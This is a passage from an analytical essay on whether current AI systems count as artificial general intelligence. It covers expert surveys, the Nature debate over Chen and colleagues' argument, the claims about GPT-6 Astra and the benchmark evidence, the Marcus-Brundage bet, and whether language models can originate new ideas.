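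AAAI's sample was 67% academic and 19% corporate. Suppose that company researchers make up 38% of the field, twice their share of the sample, and, in the most extreme case, that none of those who answered doubted scaling. Then about 94% of the other respondents must have doubted it to produce the overall 76%. Weighting company researchers at 38% would reduce the 76% to 58%, still a majority. So the shortage of company researchers can't explain AAAI's result by itself, if the people who answered the AGI questions had roughly the same mix of employers as the whole sample. Self-selection by theme is harder to rule out.

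Incentives are a problem on both sides. Company leaders who announce AGI have investors to attract and products to sell, and Jensen Huang's company sells the chips that the models run on. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety mentions a concern that companies cynically emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work seem more significant and to divert attention from harms they are already causing. The chapter questions whether a company gains from saying its technology will end humanity, but that doubt doesn't apply to a claim to have matched human intelligence.

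Researchers who doubt such claims have reputations to protect. AAAI recalls that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that other computer scientists were often sceptical of it. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. A professor may look foolish for years after declaring AGI too early, but loses little by accepting it a year late. Many academics also work on methods that would matter less if scaling turned out to be enough, and they cannot afford to train the largest models.

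AI Impacts told the people it invited that it would anonymise the results. This removes most of the reputational risk, but not a habit of caution or an attachment to one's own methods. These motives are a reason to give anonymous answers more weight than public statements by either camp, but they don't show that anybody is wrong about the machines.

### Which machines the respondents knew

AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey from 5 to 24 October, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was seven months old. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated it as the latest large expert survey. By the survey's next round, in December 2024, OpenAI had released its first models trained to reason in steps before answering. AAAI prepared its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and its report lists "large reasoning models" among the active areas of research. Of the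 surveys described above, only the Forecasting Research Institute's and Cybernews's included people who had seen models from 2026.

The 2023 forecast is not necessarily out of date, because the respondents knew that machines would improve, and their 2047 date already allowed for some improvement by 2026. New models undermine the forecast only if they are better or worse than the respondents expected. Age is more of a problem for AAAI's question, because "current AI approaches" now includes techniques that developers had barely begun to use when people answered it.

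Changes in the forecasts suggest that progress exceeded respondents' expectations. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, and another five years earlier in the next round. It would have stayed roughly the same if progress had gone as expected. Publicity about ChatGPT may explain part of the change, but the same researchers would probably still give earlier dates today than they did in 2023. According to the same review, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s, although their definitions of AGI vary.

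### How well researchers judge progress

Grace and colleagues warn that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly. Forecasts for particular tasks are one way to check whether this is true of AI researchers. In 2023, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016, which seems to be evidence that researchers in 2016 expected progress too soon.

Part of the shift may come from the way the survey works. AI Impacts kept asking about every task from 2016, including those machines seemed to have done already, and a survey in 2023 can't produce a forecast date before 2023. If researchers in 2016 expected machines to do a task by 2020, and machines did it in 2019, the forecast was slightly too pessimistic, but the date would still move later in the 2023 survey. A fair test would compare the original forecast for each task with the date machines first did it.

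However, the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. The panel has a short record, since the Institute launched it only in June 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Benchmarks may also improve faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure. Still, experts who underestimate future progress may also have an outdated view of current models.

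The Institute's superforecasters gave a median date for AGI only three years earlier than the experts did, so weak forecasting skills probably do not explain the experts' late dates. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their record is in geopolitics, however, and their skill may not transfer to AI.

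AI's results in mathematics have been surprising. Grace and colleagues point out that in April 2024, Stanford's annual AI Index still placed AI behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Competition problems have known answers, but one of the AI Impacts milestones requires more originality. A machine must routinely prove, without help, theorems that top journals would publish, and it must come up with the theorems itself. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* puts the 2023 forecast for this at 22 years, or about 2045. Respondents expected it to take 27 years for a machine to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. They expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about two decades before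 either.

In ChatGPT's first year, the forecast for the novel moved about six years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys among respondents who gave dates, while the forecast for theorems hardly changed. Researchers apparently took fluent prose as a sign that machines would soon write popular fiction, but not that they would soon do original mathematics. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the 2045 forecast for theorems was much too late, although it is debatable whether machines meet the conditions "routinely" and "without help". The forecast for the novel is harder to judge because the milestone requires only a story good enough to make the New York Times list, while a real book also needs a publisher, publicity and buyers to get there.

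Researchers may also be poor judges of their own profession. When AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over, they named computer and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 answers against 56 for healthcare and 39 for arts, entertainment, sports and media. They may be right, since they know the work, but people in other professions also know the difficulties of their own work better than those of anybody else's. Among respondents who gave dates, the forecast for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the forecast for truck drivers barely moved. Researchers probably had little basis for a forecast about their own job that changed so much so quickly.

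All this concerns predictions, and people who predict badly may still judge accurately what machines can do today. But that requires good tests, which many AI researchers think their field lacks. In AAAI's survey, 75% of those who answered the questions on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is holding back research, and 40% chose the lack of suitable methods as the biggest challenge in evaluating these systems.

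## The argument that current systems already qualify

About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already exists. Four professors at the University of California San Diego had made a detailed case for that view eight months earlier, in a comment that the journal Nature invited them to write. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current LLMs are AGI by any reasonable standard. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

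1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. Having it does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do.
4. LLMs say and do the same kinds of things, up to the level of an expert in several fields.
5. The best explanation is that LLMs have general intelligence too.

The first two steps set the standard. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, the authors look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). They compare machines with an individual person, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but unlike that group they allow gaps in ability, because every person has some.

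Step 2 answers several common objections. Experts make mistakes in their own fields, so a machine's mistakes don't by themselves show that it lacks general intelligence. People can't move eight arms independently as an octopus can, but we don't count that against human intelligence. Very few people make a revolutionary discovery, so it would be odd to require one of a machine.

Step 2 is the weak point because it doesn't separate abilities that some people lack from abilities that nearly everyone has. Some people can't follow algebra and others can't write a decent letter, but nearly every healthy adult can remember last week and learn a new job over a few months. The fact that nobody can do everything doesn't justify overlooking a machine's lack of one of these common abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore need a separate argument for each such gap, and they offer answers on learning,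 reliability and the lack of a body.

For step 4 they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is what basic schooling provides, including literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is superhuman achievement, which they don't require. They say the best LLMs have reached the first two.

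Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears a piano through the wall every evening, with wrong notes and repeated bars, concludes that a neighbour is practising. She hasn't proved it, but no other explanation fits as well. If she learns that the neighbour owns a machine that plays the piano, she should be less sure. Most replies to Chen and colleagues likewise propose another explanation for what LLMs do.

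### The Turing test result

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 asking whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation, instead of whether machines can think. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at UC San Diego, ran a version of this test and reported the results in March 2025. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment.) Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to say which was the person.

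Judges who compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have picked it about 50% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, which was not significantly different from the humans. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 21%. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, scored 23%.

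Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 and Llama to adopt a humanlike persona, and both did much worse without that instruction. The persona probably helped partly by hiding what the models could do, since a stranger who instantly answers questions on any subject doesn't seem human. The test therefore measures skill at imitation as well as general ability. ELIZA's score also shows that a program needs little to fool some judges for five minutes. Still, judges usually identified the person when the other party was ELIZA or GPT-4o, so they can use the test to tell some programs from people.

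*Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes the philosopher Ed Feser, who objects that all the evidence in the Nature comment amounts to an appeal to the Turing test. He adds that the test can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. The first objection seems unfair, because Chen and colleagues use conversation only for their lowest level of evidence. An olympiad problem, for example, has a right answer that a system can't reach just by seeming human. The second objection applies to all evidence from behaviour, including the evidence people have about each other, so Feser needs a reason to treat machines differently.

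### Performance and flexibility

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that LLMs do well on tasks without having the flexibility that general intelligence requires. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs. Nature printed a short version of their reply.

They argue first that benchmark scores can mislead. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resemble them. In a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, models kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that reaches a diagnosis without the information a doctor would need must be getting the answer from something else, perhaps the wording of the question.

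This is a good reason to distrust particular scores, but it weakens the overall argument less. A model can't have memorised the answers to problems written after its training ended, and each year's olympiad problems are new. But they are of a familiar kind, and people have published thousands of similar ones with solutions. The two sides disagree about how unfamiliar a task has to be before success on it counts as flexibility.

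Quattrociocchi and colleagues also find the economic evidence hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. But Acemoglu published his estimate in 2025, before most of the models now in use existed, and returns also depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work. Chen and colleagues had already argued that profitability may result from general intelligence but is not part of its definition.

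The next argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. LLMs may likewise give the same answers as people without having the same abilities.

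In a more direct comparison from 2025, Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, asked people and LLMs to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when they were told the evidence was uncertain.

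Chen and colleagues could say that a machine doesn't have to think like a person. That wouldn't fully answer the study by Loru and colleagues, because knowing when the evidence is too weak is part of judging well, not just a human habit. Still, they found the difference by looking at behaviour in harder cases, which is also how psychologists find out what pigeons can't do. Both examples support testing machines more widely, but neither shows that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

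Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they cite Legg and Hutter, and Goertzel. They are right that the early definitions emphasised unfamiliar environments. But Legg and Hutter's measure sets no threshold, and Goertzel calls the human level arbitrary, so neither source gives an original threshold that Chen and colleagues could have lowered.

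### Whether a known mechanism rules out intelligence

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects to step 3. He thinks that Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of human minds and LLMs as if both were black boxes. In his view only the mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting text. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. To establish AGI, he argues, somebody would have to show behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't explain.

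However, knowing how developers trained a network does not show what the trained network does when it solves a problem. Vannacci concedes that the steps are hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen goes further, telling Erika Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the abilities of LLMs emerged. Saying that an LLM predicts text explains little about how it produces a correct proof, just as natural selection explains little about how a mathematician does.

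Vannacci's condition is also too strict. A machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does, so once engineers understood a machine well enough, it could not meet the condition. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how it could be under this condition. The condition would also imply that people would no longer be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

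A weaker version of his point holds. When a person solves a hard problem, we can infer a good deal about what else they can probably do, because people have similar brains and learn in similar ways. We can infer much less from one success by an LLM. This is close to Chollet's reason for treating skill as weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. The inference in step 5 therefore needs more evidence, from more varied tasks, when the subject is a machine, but some amount could still be enough.

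### The charge that sceptics keep retreating

Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics about LLMs narrow their claims after each success. Some sceptics say LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, so they should fail at problems that are really new. When a model solves a problem that looked new, these sceptics can reply that it wasn't new enough, and they can do the same after the next success. If their theory always predicts failure just beyond the latest achievement, it doesn't explain how the models achieved what they did.

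This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that way, but people can also have good reasons to raise a standard. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Chess programs showed that it didn't, so it was sensible to stop using chess as a test. Those who believe that AGI has arrived can also change the standard, by choosing an easier definition whenever machines fall short of a harder one.

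A critic's objection is less likely to be an excuse if the critic said beforehand what would change their mind. Marcus did so in a public bet in December 2024, almost two years before anyone could check OpenAI's newest model against its terms.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that Astra might be that AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. When reporters pressed him, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*.

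Brockman was giving his own opinion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. According to Fortune (2026), he added that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after first posting and deleting a figure of 300,000. Huang had also said in March, six months before Astra, that AGI already existed. Chen and colleagues had dated its arrival even earlier.

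According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. But in a first reaction to the model on his blog, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

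Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was sure that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't, and he is probably right. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reported that in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models, including Astra, control a simulated humanoid robot, and none of them got any laundry into a washing machine. But this result wouldn't matter to someone who leaves physical skill out of general intelligence, and Chen and colleagues would say that machines don't need to match all human capabilities. Walsh and Brockman may disagree mainly about the standard for general intelligence.

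Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. She gives OpenAI's definitions as examples. The company's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans, what tasks or what tools. Her criticism applies equally to a confident denial that Astra is AGI.

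Brockman had pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested Astra independently. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the results as meaningful progress but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's results. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

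### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. The paper noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, so the Society checked Astra against tests that other researchers had proposed. The table gives some of the evidence it collected.

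| Test | What the machine has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers can't account for | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
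| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows across several applications | 41.4% |

Most of the direct results come from tests that take hours or days to run on a computer, but several older proposals are more demanding. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, which Astra can't have done within a week of its release. Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot body. The Employment Test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid for.

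The Society says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, a Spanish-language account of the review, reports that the Society thinks the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI. It also warns against treating a missing result as a failure. Astra might well pass a Turing test, for example, but the 73% result is from GPT-4.5 and depended heavily on the instructions that model was given.

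The percentages are hard to interpret without human scores on the same tasks. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would put it ahead of skilled office workers if they scored 30% on the same workflows under the same conditions, but far behind them if they scored 95%. ARC-AGI-3 results are easier to interpret because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on it.

Another problem with combined scores is that a change in the scoring method can change how models rank. Astra scored 61 at its launch on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites this as evidence against OpenAI's account, because Astra's predecessor had the same score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis revised how it scored the index, and Astra then shared first place with Fable 5.1, although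 neither model had changed.

Results from different systems can't simply be combined to argue that one of them qualifies. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The Society counts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not as a demonstrated ability of Astra.

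If one model passes a mathematics test and another passes a conversation test, they may be two specialists and not a general system, just as a hospital can employ a surgeon, an accountant and a chef who can't do each other's jobs. A company could connect the two models so that each request goes to the right one, and under Burnell and colleagues' approach, the combination would count as a single system. But someone would have to build and test the combination, since it might send a request to the wrong model or fail at tasks that need both skills.

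Developers can also combine results from different set-ups of a single model without making this obvious. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticise what they call "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to find the highest score. If a company reports the score from the best set-up for each test, there may be no single version of the system that can achieve all the reported results.

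### The Marcus–Brundage test

The Society also included the test that Marcus referred to in his reply to Huang. Marcus and Miles Brundage set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Purely as a wager, this favours Brundage only if the chance of eight successes is above about 91%. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's own forecast from the odds.

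The tasks fall into three levels:

- Four are things that one might expect of an ordinary adult: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two require expertise: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
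- Four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly because they did not want the result to depend on progress in hardware. They also ruled out using a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks. Some tailoring is acceptable, since people also study screenplays before writing their own, but it must be limited, and they suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges will decide the result, and it may give credit for a task that is clearly feasible even if nobody has tried it.

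A system that did everything on the first two levels would score six. To reach eight, it would also need two achievements that very few people could manage. Most generally intelligent adults would fail the test badly, and by Chen and colleagues' standard, prize-winning discoveries are evidence of more than ordinary general intelligence. Forrester also objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage say only that passing would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system scoring seven lacks it, so Astra could fail their test and still be AGI.

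In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Astra's published results are relevant to at least two of them. Its success at ARC-AGI-3 resembles learning a new video game, but the task covers almost any game, while ARC-AGI-3 has only simple, turn-based ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the proof-translation task, but Marcus and Brundage require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

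Forrester, a research and consulting firm, also wrote its criteria before Astra existed. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and it now says Astra just about qualifies. But a system at Forrester's first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Astra also keeps what it learns only for a single session. Forrester's standard is easy to meet because it leaves out most of what people mean by "general".

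## What counts as imagination or a new idea

Many people who think machines still fall short of general intelligence say machines lack imagination, the ability to come up with something really new. Ada Lovelace made this complaint in 1843, in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

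Turing answered her in the 1950 paper that proposed his conversation test. If she meant that machines never surprise us, he said, they often surprised him. He thought people who believed otherwise were wrongly assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives a good counterexample. Einstein published the equations of general relativity in 1915, and two years later found that they ruled out an unchanging universe with matter in it. He disliked this result and added a term to allow such a universe. In 1929 Edwin Hubble established that distant galaxies are receding, as the original equations implied. Einstein had missed what followed from his own equations, and a programmer can miss what a program will do in the same way.

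Surprise is a low standard, though, since dice rolls can surprise us too. In his other reply, Turing asked how anyone could be sure their own original work wasn't just the growth of a seed planted by their teachers.

Lovelace was also describing a machine that follows step-by-step instructions, but nobody writes the steps that an LLM follows. The modern form of her objection is that an LLM can only rearrange what people have already written in its training text.

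### Kinds of new idea

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules of a field, such as a chess opening nobody has played. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky did in the nineteenth century when they replaced Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers had accepted for two thousand years. Euclid's assumption implies that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, but in the new geometry they add up to less.

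The boundary between exploring and transforming depends on how one describes the rules. Someone who thinks mathematicians have always been free to pick assumptions and see what follows could call Bolyai's work exploration. A critic can play down almost any machine's achievement in the same way.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolgirl who works out that adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square has an idea that is new to her, although mathematicians have known it since antiquity. She may have thought just as creatively as the first person to notice it. An idea can also be new to the world without being valuable. For example, someone who types fifty random digits has almost certainly produced a number that nobody has written before, but the number is useless.

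It is hard to tell whether an LLM's idea is new even to the LLM, because a forgotten paper in its training text may contain the same idea.

### Solving problems and choosing them

Most of the impressive results so far come from problems that people chose. In one test, physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that they thought would each take a world-class expert nearly a day. Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). The physicists first marked several of its correct answers as wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. But the test covered the use of known methods, and Astra did not have to come up with the questions.

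Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports the physicist Suvrat Raju's view that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying. In a case described in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), models solved a problem that a physicist had chosen for them. Andrew Strominger of Harvard brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. It had defeated him and his collaborators, but they understood it well enough to state it clearly. One model proposed an answer, and another proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with "a creative person", and he may have been right about the models' work on the solution.

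Hassabis's test is whether AI can come up with a conjecture, a statement that someone thinks is true but hasn't proved. In a September 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he said that AI could perhaps prove a conjecture but couldn't yet come up with one. Taken literally, this was already false, because Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine, two programs mentioned in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), generate conjectures in graph theory and number theory. Hassabis presumably meant important conjectures, since heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he wants "groundbreaking" ones.

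LLMs can pick research topics too. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who had ChatGPT and Claude suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and draft a paper together. The models took hours, and people then spent weeks checking the result. Any doubt must therefore be about whether machines choose well, which a test with an answer key can't measure.

### Whether LLMs can only recombine

Sceptics often argue that LLMs can only recombine what they have seen, because developers train them to predict likely continuations of existing text. General intelligence takes more than recombination, they say, so LLMs don't have it. These critics often call LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching together pieces of language without reference to their meaning. Their complaint was about meaning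 more than originality, but people now use the phrase for both.

The claim about training is true of the first stage. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. But those probabilities depend on the passage, so if it states a new theorem and starts to prove it, the best prediction may be a correct next step that no existing document contains. Training can therefore reward a model for learning to reason, although it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

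Later training changes what earns a reward. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When a program checks the answers, a correct solution earns the same reward whether or not it resembles anything people have written. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a striking example, although it isn't an LLM. It learned from human games, then from playing against itself, and it searched through possible continuations before each move. In 2016 its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished professionals. DeepMind's team said the program had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo chose its moves to win, not to match what a person would play.

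This helps only where someone can define success. The rules of Go determine who won, and software can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can reliably tell whether a question is interesting. A system also learns only from its own attempts, so it can't be rewarded for an idea it never tries.

The claim that LLMs recombine is hard to assess because "recombine" has such a broad meaning. Every proof in Euclid combines the same few assumptions and kinds of step. If recombination includes combining steps of reasoning, LLMs may well do nothing else, but that rules out very little. If it means rearranging familiar phrases, it doesn't explain how a model solves 49 unpublished physics problems. In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues respond similarly to the charge that LLMs are stochastic parrots, pointing out that LLMs solve new mathematics problems and that training on computer code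 improves their reasoning about other subjects. They add that human intelligence may itself be a sophisticated stochastic parrot, which is close to Turing's question about seeds. This point is weaker, because not knowing how people think is no evidence that machines think as well as people do.

The record so far supports sceptics better than the argument from training does. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' most prestigious prize, said in February 2026 that he hadn't seen an LLM come up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI contributions to the first two but put a question mark beside the third, which is roughly Boden's transformational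 kind. This record can go out of date. A physicist's November 2026 preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from Astra, at least attempts something of that kind, though one critic called it a "publicity stunt", according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

The remaining claim is that general intelligence takes more than recombination. Most of what people call imagination in daily life, such as making up a bedtime story or fixing a tap with the wrong tools, is combination or exploration. A machine therefore shouldn't have to transform a field to count as generally intelligent, but it seems fair to require it to notice when one of its assumptions is wrong, as ordinary people do fairly often.

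### Obedient students and missed connections

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, draws on his own career to express this doubt in *The Einstein AI model*. He got top marks at school and could predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who had few ideas and struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building "very obedient students" like him, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he could have read. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that AI would compress a century of discovery into five to ten years, but Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued.

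Wolf expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' before long, but said this wouldn't change his mind. He would count it, like AlphaGo's move, as a top student's answer to somebody else's question. He thought the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing Go, an example Hassabis also uses.

Wolf repeated the argument in June 2025, telling Fortune (2025) that discovery and art require the most interesting result, not the most likely one. Reinforcement learning weakens his point about likelihood, but his point about obedience is harder to dismiss. Developers train assistants to be agreeable because customers want that, as Wolf acknowledges, so the same methods might produce a more argumentative model. But people often contradict textbooks without good reason, so a model would also need a good reason to disagree, as Copernicus had.

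The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist in an interview why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two causes of symptoms pointed to a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025). In 2023 Cowen had quipped that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by February 2025 he was less sure. Patel told Cowen that nobody had given a good answer.

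Part of the answer may be that connections are harder to notice than they seem in hindsight. Ten thousand facts form about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them useless, so knowing the facts is only a small part of finding a useful connection. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that nature does something similar. Nobody has memorised as much as an LLM, so Patel is comparing LLMs with an imaginary person. Cowen's quip also has some merit, because a chatbot does nothing between questions, while a doctor can have an idea on the way home.

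None of this fully resolves the puzzle. An LLM can consider far more pairs than any doctor, so if it could judge well which ones matter, we would expect it to find some that do. The factual part of Patel's question was out of date by late 2026, because machines had helped produce new results in mathematics and physics. But most of those results came from problems that people had set, and Patel was asking about things a system would notice without being told to look.

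### The Einstein test

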